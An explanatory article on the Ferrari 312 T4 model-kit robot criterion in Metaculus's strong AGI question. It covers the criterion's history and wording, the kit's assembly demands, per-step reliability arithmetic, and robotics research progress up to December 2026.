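# The Ferrari 312 T4 model-kit criterion in Metaculus's strong AGI question

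## What the question asks and where the robot criterion came from

The Ferrari 312 T4 model-kit criterion is one of four conditions in a public forecasting question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can handle the range of tasks people can. The question, number 5121 on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks when developers will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. To meet this criterion, a system must be able to control a robot that builds a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, using instructions written for people. Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) lists Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, as the question's author and 23 August 2020 as its opening date. Metaculus also runs an older and easier question about the first "weakly general" AI system.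 Forecasters commonly call the older one the weak AGI question and Barnett's the strong AGI question.

Metaculus launched publicly in 2015, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*. On a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site merges these into one community forecast. The median is the date that splits the merged forecast in half. One older snapshot on Metaculus shows a median of 4 April 2030, with quartiles at 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038. The community then gave a one in four chance that the question would resolve before October 2026, and a one in four chance that it would resolve after April 2038 or not at all. By late 2026 about 1,900 people had made forecasts, and Metaculus showed a median of 15 April 2030.

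### The four criteria and how the question resolves

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on a prediction-market site, reproduces the rules in full. A single system has to meet four criteria:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Judges converse with the system and with human participants by text, image and audio file, and try to unmask the machine. Their instructions are to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. One pass is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test well designed.
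- It has the robotic ability to assemble the Ferrari kit or an equivalent. This is the robot criterion.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and scores at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90.0% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. Only the first answer to each problem counts, and the program has to pass every test case.

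Metaculus has since relaxed the MMLU criterion. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which records the page as it stood on 15 March 2026, includes the 90% average but not the 75% floor.

All four tasks in the strong AGI question need only be "completable by at least some humans". The weak AGI question set a lower limit in October 2020, when its tasks were ones a typical college-educated person could easily complete. The strong question can therefore fairly require an expert modeller's skill of the robot, even if most people would give up on the kit.

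The rules also require a "unified" system. Barnett gives the example of a system that can explain its reasoning on a test question, or report its progress aloud and identify objects while it assembles the model. He adds that the requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, one for each criterion, and not to add a test of introspection. This matters a good deal for the robot criterion, because an engineer could connect a strong language model to a separately trained policy (the learned program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements). Whether the pair counts as one system depends on how closely the parts work together, which the rules give no way to measure.

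Manifold lists three ways the question can resolve, and whichever happens first decides it. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four criteria. The developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system is able to meet them. Or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The question might therefore resolve without anyone building the car, if a laboratory with a good reputation announced that its system could do it.

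The resolution date is the first date on which a public talk, paper or press release describes the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that the system qualifies comes later. If a robot finished the kit in June and a January paper had described the same system, the question could resolve as of January. It is debatable whether that paper would need to mention assembly.

### The robot criterion phrase by phrase

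Much of the two-sentence criterion needs interpretation. It opens with "general robotic capabilities" and gives the kit as an example of what a robot with such capabilities could do. A machine with 3D scans of every part and a program hand-written for this one car might finish the model and still not meet the criterion, since it could do nothing else. A judge could not tell this from a video of the finished car and would have to know how the system worked.

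"Autonomously" excludes teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. It is less clear whether it excludes smaller kinds of help, such as a technician unpacking the parts and laying them out in order, changing a gripper between stages, or picking up a screw that the robot has dropped. Laying out parts beforehand seems fairly harmless. Helping the robot in the middle of the build is harder to reconcile with "autonomously", but no rule separates the two cases.

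Actuators are the motors, grippers and other components that make a robot move. Because the system may have "appropriate actuators", the developers can choose the hardware, and the test is mainly of the software. The robot doesn't need a humanoid body. Two arms bolted to a bench would be enough, and the plain wording also allows fingers or screwdriver attachments made for this kit. Other proposed tests are stricter. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, a list from a group that surveys AI researchers, includes assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, but with "non-specialized robotics hardware". A commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, prefers the Wozniak test, in which a robot enters a random American home and brews coffee with whatever machine is there. Building a coffee maker into the robot counts as cheating.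 The developers of a kit-building robot, by contrast, can choose the room, the lighting and the table.

"Human-readable instructions" suggests the sort of guide a hobbyist would follow. The system must work from that guide, so a robot that needs an engineer to translate each step into coordinates would not qualify. But Barnett's wording does not limit what else the system may have learned beforehand, whereas the weak AGI question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data and less than 100 hours of play on a video game. A developer could therefore have a robot practise on the same Ferrari kit hundreds of times, and the only objection would be that the result was not "general".

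The question doesn't define "satisfactorily". People could reasonably disagree about whether a finished model passes if it has a scratched panel, a wheel that sticks or a screw left over. The rules give Metaculus' administrators an explicit say over the design of the Turing test but not over the quality of the car, so whoever resolves the question has to judge that.

The robot may assemble the Ferrari "or the equivalent of" it, and "a sufficiently similar demonstration" is also acceptable. Some flexibility was sensible, because a particular kit from 2021 will not stay on sale for ever. Equivalence could refer to the number of parts, their size, how they join or how long the build takes. On a generous reading, any large model kit would do, perhaps even a piece of machinery. On a stricter reading, it would have to be another kit of about the same difficulty. The stricter reading of the first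 phrase is more convincing, because there was little point in naming so specific a product if any kit would do. The second phrase is looser, and an administrator could rely on it to accept a different kind of assembly. This wording probably affects when the criterion is met more than any other part of it.

Finally, a single demonstration is enough. The full text sets no time limit or required success rate, so a robot could take a month to build the car, or fail on ninety-nine kits before finishing the hundredth, and still meet the criterion. A factory would require much more of the same robot.

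### From the weak question to the Ferrari kit

The strong AGI question grew out of dissatisfaction with the weak one. Anthony (2020) opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020, seven months before Barnett's. According to its background text on Metaculus, the motive was that expert surveys showed wide disagreement. In one survey, half of AI researchers put even odds on "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not give it even odds until 2100 or later. Anthony hoped that a question with definite criteria would narrow the range.

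A system without a body could meet all the criteria Anthony chose. It has to pass a text-chat Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, and score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret. It has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the exam pages. It also has to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms.

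Forecasters discussed the shortcomings that October, in the comments under a post by Linch (2020), *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*. At the time, the weak question defined "an artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly", and a commenter named jacobpfau called its result the "Metaculus median AGI timeline". The commenter matthew.vandermerwe replied that the criteria were quite different from what people normally mean by AGI, and that it was unclear how many forecasters had read them. Jacobpfau agreed, said that without the Atari criterion the question would be "far from AGI", and mentioned helping with a new question by Barnett that was still open for feedback.

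That was on 8 October 2020. The new question was probably the strong AGI question, but this is not certain, since 5121 has a listed opening date more than six weeks earlier and jacobpfau did not give a number. The web address of one copy on Metaculus fits the same story. It contains the phrase "stronger operationalization", apparently left over from an earlier title. (To operationalise a concept is to turn it into conditions that someone can check.)

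The four criteria cannot all date from the opening day. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020, and forecasters took it up quickly. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) opened on the 28th of that month. APPS appeared in May 2021. By 2022, *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* had reproduced all four criteria, including the "circa-2021" Ferrari, under the label "Barnettian AGI". The list therefore took its present form between May 2021 and the middle of 2022.

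The robot criterion is harder to date. It may have been added with APPS or a little earlier. The phrase "circa-2021" suggests 2021, especially since Anthony had used the same wording in January 2020 for a "circa-2015-2020" SAT exam, a range ending that year. It remains unknown whether the August 2020 list mentioned a robot.

The robot criterion's wording did not change in later edits. It is identical on Manifold and in the March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, although the MMLU floor had been removed by then. The link did change. In the 2026 copy, it leads to a page of assembly guides from DeAgostini, the kit's publisher, archived on 9 January 2025, so someone updated the link on or after that date.

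Barnett appears not to have published his reasons for picking this kit, so any account of them is inference. The best clue is the definition of "unified". The weak question's example is a system that can report its progress and identify objects "during videogame play". Barnett kept the sentence almost intact but changed that phrase to "during model assembly". This suggests that the kit replaced the Atari game as the one task in which the system has to act over many steps and cannot simply produce an answer, and that the change moved this task from a screen to the physical world.

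Model building was also a familiar idea among AI forecasters. Besides the LEGO task from AI Impacts, there is a Metaculus question titled *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction*. A commercial kit suits such questions because it comes with instructions for people, anyone can buy the same box, and photographs show what the result should look like. These advantages don't explain the choice of a Ferrari, which may have been picked simply because the kit was available to buy.

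Barnett seems to have moved on from the four-part definition. In a comment under *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, evidently his, he calls it "out of date" and recommends a newer Metaculus question of his as more thorough and clearer. That question has no assembly task and relies entirely on a Turing test of at least two hours, with judges who are experts on contemporary AI and its failures. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

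## What building the kit demands of a robot

The kit began as a part-work, a model sold in instalments with instructions for each batch of parts. Papermates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in a database for modellers, lists DeAgostini as the brand and 2014 as the release year. Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), the manual for the first six sessions, dates from the same year. Agora Models later reissued the car in 12 packs, and its *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01* repeats Centauria's first session almost word for word. The design was about seven years old in 2021, so "circa-2021" in the robot criterion probably refers to the edition on sale at the time.

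The build has 112 stages and produces a car about 550 mm long that weighs 2.65 kg. The kit has 450 to 500 parts, depending on how one counts decals and spares, and Agora supplies more than 200 screws to hold them together. The builder makes a twelve-cylinder engine with its pipes and wiring, a cockpit with sprung pedals, steering that turns the front wheels, and suspension at all four corners. The bodywork then covers most of this.

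### The work at the bench

Many of the joints are easier than they look, because the designers gave a large share of the parts semicircular pins, notches or off-centre holes that let two pieces fit together only one way round. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 04*, for example, even the tiny dial of the fire extinguisher's pressure gauge has a semicircular connection that fixes its orientation. A robot that can find the pin and the hole has a good chance of fitting such parts correctly. Steps are harder when the shape of the parts doesn't determine what to do.

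The builder has to tell 19 types of screw apart, for example. Stage 9 in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* is devoted to 16 of them, A to P, with a sample of each and a table of sizes. Types R, S and T come with a second rear wing in stage 105. Types B and N are both 2.3 mm across and 5 mm long with round heads, and differ only in colour. Types J and N differ only in thread. J has a coarse thread that cuts its own groove in plastic, while N has a finer one for metal holes already threaded at the factory. A camera mounted above the bench might well miss that difference. A robot could avoid the problem by keeping each stage's screws in separate trays, but it would have to keep track of those trays for a long time, because later stages often use screws from earlier ones.

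The robot also has to judge how far to turn each screw. On the first front wheel, the builder tightens the screw fully and then loosens it by half a turn so that the wheel can rotate. For the left rear suspension, Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 08* tells the builder to drive two screws partway, tighten a third fully, and then return to the first two. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 09* warns that overtightening one of the shock absorber screws can damage the joint behind it.

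Flexible parts are probably harder still, because they change shape whenever a gripper touches them. Twelve spark-plug leads run from the distributor to the two banks of cylinders. The builder checks that each is 80 or 100 mm long, widens one end with a cocktail stick to a depth of no more than 2 mm, and pushes a cap into the opening. The builder then runs each lead in front of the intake trumpets (small funnels that feed air to the engine) and under a flange, and fits it over its own pin on the cylinder head. Each lead in place makes the next pin harder to reach.

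The fuel system poses the same problem with 13 thinner lines. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 03*, the builder fits them to four small connectors, stacks the connectors, and runs twelve of the lines to the injectors along routes shown in drawings. Once stacked, the other three connectors cover any mistake on the bottom one. The builder also has to fit small springs that hold the exhaust pipes. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 10*, the builder hooks one eyelet over a pin, stretches the spring across the pipe and hooks the other eyelet on the far side. Agora suggests long-nosed tweezers for this.

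Parts differ in how much force they need and can withstand. The trumpets carry a fine mesh that deforms under pressure, so the builder has to press each trumpet into place without touching the mesh. If a trumpet resists, Agora advises against forcing it and suggests widening the hole slightly with a file or drill bit. Two stages later, joining the crankcase to the top of the engine takes some force. A robot would have to judge from the resistance alone whether a part is crooked, the hole is too tight or the joint is simply stiff. Fitting the rear wing is even more awkward. The builder wedges a hand between the wing's upright and a suspension arm and uses it as a lever, switching from side to side until four pins go in. A gripper has no obvious way to copy that, although a robot could perhaps use a purpose-made tool instead.

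Other steps allow only one attempt, or close to it:

- **Decals.** The builder soaks each water-slide decal for about 30 seconds, slides it off its backing onto the spoiler and nudges it into place with a cotton bud. The first two have to dry, usually for several hours, before the third goes on.
- **Chrome and glue.** Plastic glue does not stick to chrome, so the builder first scrapes the chrome off the joining surfaces with abrasive paper and a knife, without marking the surfaces that will show. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 07*, the builder then glues the main rear wing to its side plate and keeps the two at right angles while the glue dries.
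- **Cutting.** In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 11*, the builder cuts silver tape into strips 3 mm wide to hold down cables, and cuts a 13 mm length of clear tube with one end at 45 degrees.

The builder also has to take finished work apart. The most demanding case comes near the end, in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*. To fit a different rear wing, the builder removes the old wing, the exhaust supports and the rear shock absorbers, presses in a new suspension support, and puts the shock absorbers back. The model is complete and painted by then, so a mistake can damage much more than it could when the builder first fitted these parts.

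These details also matter when deciding whether another kit is equivalent, because a kit with 450 parts could be much easier to build if it had no hoses, decals or glue.

### Reading the manual

Most of the information is in photographs. A typical step has one or two sentences of text beside a picture with circles around the pins, arrows pointing to the holes and an inset showing the joint from another angle. The text is often just an instruction to fit the part "as shown". Step 7 of stage 21 has a picture and no text. To follow these pages, a robot has to match a photograph of a part to the real part, which may be lying upside down on the bench, and then work out how to position it against the piece it attaches to.

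Left and right can also be confusing, because they refer to the car as the driver would see it, which can be the reverse of the picture. In stage 104, for example, the right side plate of the new wing is on the left of the photograph. Some parts have an L or an R moulded into them, but the builder has to shave the letters off two of the engine supports before fitting those parts.

The part-work format makes the manual harder to follow. Subscribers received parts in an order that suited the publisher, and the instructions still follow that order. The builder assembles the seat in stage 4, tries it in the cockpit in stage 24, takes it out again and finally fits it in stage 50. The front left suspension begins in stage 5 and joins the chassis in stage 46, in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 06*. The front brake lines go on in stage 39 and come off in stage 41, both in Agora Models' *Ferrari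 312 T4 Pack 05*, and the builder glues them on permanently in stage 47. At stage 98, Agora recommends reading ahead to stage 100 before returning, because the bodywork described in stage 98 does not arrive until stage 100. A robot therefore needs a reliable record of dozens of half-built sections, including where it put them and which joints are temporary.

The instructions also contain at least one apparent mistake. In stage 71, three type G screws hold the left rear suspension. In stage 72, the text specifies type D for the right side, despite the words "like the left". The two types are the same length but differ by 0.2 mm in diameter. A human builder would probably notice the discrepancy, or feel that the screw was too tight, and use type G. A robot that followed the text exactly could damage the hole.

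### How reliable each step has to be

The 12 manuals contain 717 numbered steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and errors are independent and can't be repaired, its chance of finishing the car is *p*^717. The bodywork goes on in stage 100, after 636 steps, so the table also gives the chance of getting that far.

| Success rate per step | Chance of reaching the end of stage 100 (636 steps) | Chance of finishing every stage (717 steps) |
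|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| 99.9% | 53% | 49% |
| 99.99% | 94% | 93% |

A robot that gets 99 steps in 100 right would almost never finish the kit. For even odds of finishing, it needs to get about 99.90% of steps right. The question requires only one success, so a developer could keep trying with new kits, but would need about 1,350 of them on average at 99% per-step accuracy and about two at 99.9%.

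The ability to repair mistakes affects the chance of finishing more than anything else. At 99% per step, a robot makes about seven errors in a build. If it notices and corrects nine in ten of them, its effective success rate rises to 99.9% per step and its chance of finishing rises from 0.07% to 49%, with no gain in dexterity. It could do this by detecting about 95% of its errors and fixing about 95% of those it detects.

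The manuals are well suited to this. Nearly every stage ends with a photograph of the result, and in stage 7 Agora tells builders to compare their work with it and correct the assembly if necessary. Loose screws and swapped leads are easy to fix. A torn decal, a crushed mesh or a stripped hole is harder to fix, and the two halves of the side bodywork may break if the builder tries to separate them. No rule forbids the developers from keeping a second kit for spare parts, but the robot would have to fetch and fit any replacement itself for the build to remain clearly autonomous.

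The calculation is rough, and its assumptions are wrong in ways that push the result both up and down. Some steps involve no assembly, such as step 2 of stage 24, which is only a note on how accurately the manufacturer has reproduced the fuel filler. Others involve a lot of work. A single step in stage 15 covers the routing of all the spark-plug leads, and one in stage 81 requires going back to stage 79 to assemble an entire wheel rim. Difficulty is very uneven. If a robot never failed at a routine step but managed the 20 hardest only 90% of the time, its chance of finishing without repairs would be 12%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A badly calibrated camera might spoil many steps in one build and none in the next, which would make a perfect run more likely than the average error rate would imply. Even so, small differences in reliability have very large effects over a build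 this long, and a robot that can recover from its mistakes can make several and still finish.

### What would count as a satisfactory car

The robot criterion requires the car to be "satisfactorily" assembled, but the manuals don't make clear where the build ends. By the end of stage 100, the model has its wheels, standard rear wing and bodywork, and most people would call it finished. The remaining 81 steps swap the slick tyres for rain tyres, replace the wing with the larger one that Ferrari used at Monaco and Long Beach, and add two stands for displaying the bodywork separately. Agora presents the rain tyres as something to fit "if you wish", and the larger wing as a replacement that the builder can make. There is a strong case that a robot could stop at stage 100 and still meet the criterion, and it would then not have to take the rear suspension apart.

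Several finishing touches are optional, including darkening the recesses of the engine with diluted paint, ageing the seat, bundling the leads with fine steel wire and running metal wire inside the brake lines. It would be unreasonable to fail a robot for leaving these out. The builder can also choose between the solid and outline race numbers that Agora supplies.

Some pieces are left over even when the kit is built correctly. Agora supplies three type J screws in stage 8, but the builder uses only two, and one of the five small wheel bolts supplied in stage 40 is a spare. A builder who fits the rain tyres will also have four slick tyres left over.

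A judge could get firmer evidence than appearance by testing the moving parts. The pedals should spring back after a press, the steering wheel should turn the front wheels, the rear shock absorbers should compress, and the front wheels should rotate. The judge could also undo four screws underneath, lift off the bodywork and compare the engine with the photographs. That would be a fair test of the leads and fuel lines, which are among the hardest parts of the build and would hardly show in a video of the closed car.

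## How close robots had come by December 2026

By early December 2026, apparently no one had publicly reported a robot building a complete scale-model kit or a large brick set from its manual, though a small demonstration could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest well-documented result on real hardware is probably a pair of robot arms assembling a toy with seven parts to fit. They succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, after training on the same toy.

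Scripted assembly is much older. In 2018, engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two industrial arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, more than half of which was spent planning the movements. The system found the parts with a 3D camera and worked out its own motions, but the engineers had programmed the order of the steps. It could not have read the instruction leaflet or assembled a different chair. Later work has tried to remove both limits.

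### Planning from a manual

In *Manual2Skill*, Tie, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both pictures and text, to read the instructions. The model receives images of the manual and of the real parts, and produces an assembly graph, a tree with single parts at the bottom, sub-assemblies above them and the finished item at the top. The tree also sets the order of work. For each step, a second network predicts how the parts should sit relative to one another, using three numbers for position and three for rotation. A motion planner then calculates how the robot arms should move. The team built several real IKEA items this way.

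A mistake in the graph affects every later step, so the arms may position a part precisely but in the wrong place. The graph also shows which parts meet but not how they join, which matters a great deal for a kit with 19 types of screw. A successor, Manual2Skill++, adds explicit information about connectors, according to *JARVIS* (2026). Two other recent systems don't read a printed manual. BrickCraft works out its steps from a digital design, and ManualVLA generates intermediate pictures from the goal. The robot criterion specifies human-readable instructions, so neither approach would be enough by itself.

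*JARVIS* tested the whole process, from looking at the pictures to placing the parts, on LEGO models in a physics simulator. Each of the 50 test tasks starts from a partly built model and requires a simulated arm to add between 1 and 29 bricks. The language model sees a wordless manual and an overhead camera view, and writes a program that moves the arm. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. With only general commands for the arm, nine language models averaged 7.9. With ready-made skills for gripping and placing bricks, they averaged 14.7, and the best, DeepSeek-V4.1, reached 17.4.

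These scores are low even under a lenient rule, which counts a brick as placed if it ends up within 5 cm of its target. The three strongest models did much worse on longer tasks. With few bricks already in place, they averaged 40 points when they had to add one or two bricks and 18 when they had to add three to five. They averaged 4 when they had to add six or more to a structure of at least 79 bricks.

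Many of the problems arose in planning, before the arm moved. When the researchers checked the models' plans separately, the best one covered only a quarter of the required steps. For the steps that a model identified, the smallest average position error was about 17 mm, roughly two LEGO studs if the simulated bricks are life-size.

Most of the nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of December 2026 would probably do better, and a developer could also add more cameras. But the Ferrari manual is harder to follow than a LEGO manual in several ways, and a planner that misses most of the steps in a short task is far from able to handle 717 steps.

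### Joining parts precisely

The evidence on precise joining is more encouraging. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, to do much of the trial and error that robotics researchers normally do. Their laboratory had eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own agent. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

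The work has two stages. In the first, an agent builds the tools for running experiments, with feedback from a person. These tools keep the arms within safe limits, put the objects back after each attempt and check whether the attempt succeeded. The agent needs only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to build the check. One check for a zip tie uses two camera views to test whether the strap has gone through the head.

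In the second stage the agent works alone. It runs the policy on the robot, examines the logs, reads research papers, changes the training code and tries again. Agents at different stations copy each other's successful changes and drop the ideas that fail.

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into holes 4 mm wide, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. For the pins, the agents had to produce a policy that succeeded 50 times in a row. One robot took more than an hour and a half to reach a near-perfect rate, while eight robots in parallel took about 40 minutes. The agents also reached what the team calls a high success rate at seating graphics cards in a motherboard, helped by notes from the pin task.

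The 99% figure counts a run as successful even if it took up to eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded only 40% of the time would still finish within nine tries in 99% of runs. The real attempts were not independent, because the policy could respond to what had just gone wrong, but its success rate on a single try could still be far below 99%. Retrying would help with the kit's screws but not its decals.

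The experiments also left out some of the work, because the reset after each attempt put the robot at the start of the hardest part, such as inserting the pin. The results therefore show less about whether a robot can find the right pin on a crowded bench and pick it up the right way round. Even with retries, 99% per step is below the roughly 99.9% that a robot would need for an even chance of finishing the car.

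Work in simulation goes further. *AlphaNIST*, an October 2026 project, trained one policy on the twenty tasks of a standard test board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of the board's parts are as small as 4 mm, and a nut that goes on at an angle can jam or damage the thread. The policy was rewarded only for completing the task, and it practised from half-finished assemblies so that it could learn the final steps first. The project trained another policy to fit ten parts in one run, which required choosing an order in which no installed part blocked the gripper.

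Coding agents that solve a task in simulation can still fail at it on a real robot, as Xiao and colleagues found with the T-shaped block. All three agents solved that task in simulation by writing control rules, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied from one attempt to the next.

### Remembering what has been done

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short series of movements. Most of these models use only the current image or the last few. This is a serious weakness in assembly, where two stages can look almost the same. For example, a wheel with a loose screw looks much like one with a tight screw, so a robot with no memory of earlier steps may skip the tightening or do it twice.

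Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, extended the memory of an existing NVIDIA model, GR00T N1.7, to about 8,000 time steps, or between four and five minutes. They placed a small neural network inside each of 16 layers of the part that generates movements. Most of a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but these small networks keep learning while the robot works. At each time step *t*, the layer turns its input into a key *K*, a value *V* and a query *Q*, and then adjusts the small network's weights *W* so that the network *f* does better at predicting the value from the key:

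*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η ∇‖*f*(*K*ₜ; *W*ₜ₋₁) − *V*ₜ‖²

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The layer then runs the query through the updated network, and the output *f*(*Q*ₜ; *W*ₜ) reflects what has happened so far. The network stays the same size however long the robot works, so a longer history doesn't slow the robot down.

The team tested the model on three construction toys, using two robot arms and four cameras. The table's last column gives the best result among three comparison models, including the original GR00T N1.7.

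| Toy and task | Robot data for this task | Average completion score | Complete successes | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pup Go Car: fit and screw down the roof and one wheel | 8 hours | 89% | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Circuit: fit two or three components in a new arrangement | 6 hours | 78% | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Gear Bot: fit two gears, four wheels and a head, then drive the toy | 5 hours | 71% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

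The completion scores look much better than the success counts because a run that fails near the end still earns most of the points. On the car, the average score was 89%, but fewer than half the runs succeeded completely. Gear Bot has ten stages and takes about five minutes. If the stages were equally hard and independent, its 2 successes in 10 runs would imply about 85% reliability per stage. With only ten runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 94%, and even 94% is far below what the kit requires.

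In July 2026, Jim Fan of NVIDIA, one of the paper's senior authors, posted an uncut video of a robot assembling a toy vehicle. The robot was almost certainly running RoboTTT and building the Pup Go Car, since the project page by Jiang and colleagues shows that toy being assembled in full at normal speed. The page describes a five-minute assembly, while the runs in the paper averaged two minutes and covered only the roof and one wheel. The video may show more of the car than the trials did, and the published success rate applies only to the shorter task. The policy had trained on eight hours of data from that toy, and it was copying demonstrations, with no manual to follow.

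Longer memory did help. In an earlier round of tests, the average score rose from 44% when the team pretrained the model on histories of 1,000 time steps to 72% with 8,000, and the gains had not levelled off. Five minutes is still very short compared with the Ferrari build, but a robot could keep a written record of the whole build and use a memory like RoboTTT's within each stage.

The model could also correct some of its own mistakes. The team had people take over whenever the robot went wrong, and trained the model to connect each error with the correction that followed it. This raised its score on the car by 36%. When the screwdriver missed the roof screw, the robot lifted the arm, lined it up again and tried again, while the comparison models carried on as if the screw were tight. When a person pulled off a part the robot had fitted, the robot put the roof back in 15 of 20 trials and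 the tyre in 18 of 20.

In *JARVIS*, by contrast, general-purpose language models were poor at recovery. On 25 tasks in which something disturbed the build, their average score rose only from 54.7 to 55.1. Reviewing its own attempt once lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the main test from 17.1 to 12.8, although written lessons from earlier tasks raised it to 18.6. So robots can learn to repair errors they have practised repairing, but there is much weaker evidence that they can diagnose and repair a new kind of error, such as a misprint in the manual.

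### Working with unfamiliar objects

The rules probably allow some practice on the Ferrari kit, but it would be hard to collect hours of demonstrations for each of its 717 steps. The cost of an attempt therefore depends heavily on how much demonstration a robot needs to learn a new task.

The circuit toy gives some evidence on this. Jiang and colleagues trained on 20 arrangements of its components and tested on the other 60, so the test layouts were new but used familiar parts. In a separate test, the robot watched one video of a person building an unseen layout and then copied it in 6 of 10 trials. The best comparison model that could use such a video succeeded in none. According to NVIDIA, Skild AI's S1 model is similarly meant to perform long, unfamiliar tasks after seeing a single video, without further training. A developer could film someone building the Ferrari, but a video may not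 be what Barnett meant by instructions.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, needs much less data for each task. It is a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. Its training data include 100,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports NVIDIA's results on 50 tasks. The model completed 40 of them at least once without any demonstrations. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

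Five demonstrations are far less than the hours RoboTTT needed, although the tasks may be much simpler. If the kit's steps were equally easy to teach, a developer could demonstrate all of them in a reasonable time. The remaining difficulty would be reliability, since a 95% success rate is far too low for such a long build. GR00T 2 also lets a separate AI agent call its skills in order and respond to errors. This suits a long manual, but again raises the question of whether the agent and the policy form one unified system.

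### Humanoids, hands and factory work

A robot can build a model kit without leaving the table, so humanoid robots' ability to run or jump is less relevant than their ability to handle objects. So far, their results with objects mostly involve larger things. *ζ₀* (2026) added a system for predicting the scene and the robot's own body to existing humanoid policies, and tested it on six tasks with ten trials each. The best version succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 75% for the policy it was built on. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials on the three longest tasks, which were clearing a table, avoiding obstacles and tidying a scene, though none of these requires the accuracy needed to fit a fuel line.

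Factory work comes closer, although most of the evidence is from companies. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, that Siemens is evaluating it, and that the firm MicroAGI is using it to swap Ethernet cables with a single arm. Le Fil Robotique's *Simplexity Robotics entraîne un seul robot à servir deux tours CNC* (2026) relays Simplexity's claim that one robot, trained on 600 recorded movements, loads parts into two lathes with about half a millimetre to spare. But a factory robot repeats a small number of operations on identical parts, while the kit requires hundreds of different operations, most of them only once.

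Robotic hands with fingers and touch sensors are becoming easier to buy. According to Build Fast with AI, NVIDIA has paired a Unitree humanoid with five-fingered, touch-sensing hands as a standard machine for research laboratories, and sales are due to start in late 2026. Such hands might help robots handle soft tubes and work in tight spaces, but most of the assembly results above came from simpler equipment.

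### Whether hardware or software is the larger obstacle

Part of the evidence that software was holding robots back comes from experiments that kept the hardware the same. On the circuit toy, the original GR00T N1.7 completed 3 of 20 runs and RoboTTT completed 13 of 20 with the same arms and cameras. People also presumably produced the training demonstrations by operating the robot remotely, so the arms were able to build Gear Bot under human control. On its own, the robot lacked the ability to decide what to do next and to notice when something had gone wrong.

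Fan blames a shortage of data. According to humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, he argues that a robot can collect teleoperation data for at most 24 hours a day, and in practice for about three. He proposes training robots mainly on videos of people. EgoScale was trained on 20,000 hours of such video, then on 50 hours of sensor-glove recordings and only 4 hours of teleoperation, and could sort cards and handle syringes. If this approach keeps working, robots could learn delicate skills without thousands of hours of teleoperation.

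The argument that hardware is the limit is strongest for steps that depend on touch. RoboTTT receives camera images and the positions of its own joints, but no touch signal. A camera can't show why an intake trumpet won't go in, and the gripper often blocks the view just as the part is being fitted. In *ENPIRE*, the coding agents supplemented vision with an estimate of force to check whether a pin had gone in. Two-fingered grippers also make assembly awkward. *AlphaNIST* notes that fitting one part can take several changes of grasp, and each change is another chance to drop it.

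People in videos have five-fingered hands, so the skills they show probably transfer more easily to a robot hand of the same shape than to a two-fingered gripper. Better hands could therefore make the video data more useful, as well as making the robot's movements more precise.

For the robot criterion, software looks like a larger obstacle than hardware. Developers can solve many hardware problems by choosing different equipment, which the rules allow. Reading hundreds of pictures correctly and recovering from unfamiliar mistakes are harder problems to avoid. This is less certain for the spark-plug leads and fuel lines, because the toys in these experiments have nothing like them. A fairly simple test would be for a skilled person to try to build the Ferrari by remote control with the same arms. Finishing the car would show that the hardware is good enough, and any steps that couldn't be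 completed would show what the arms and grippers still lack.

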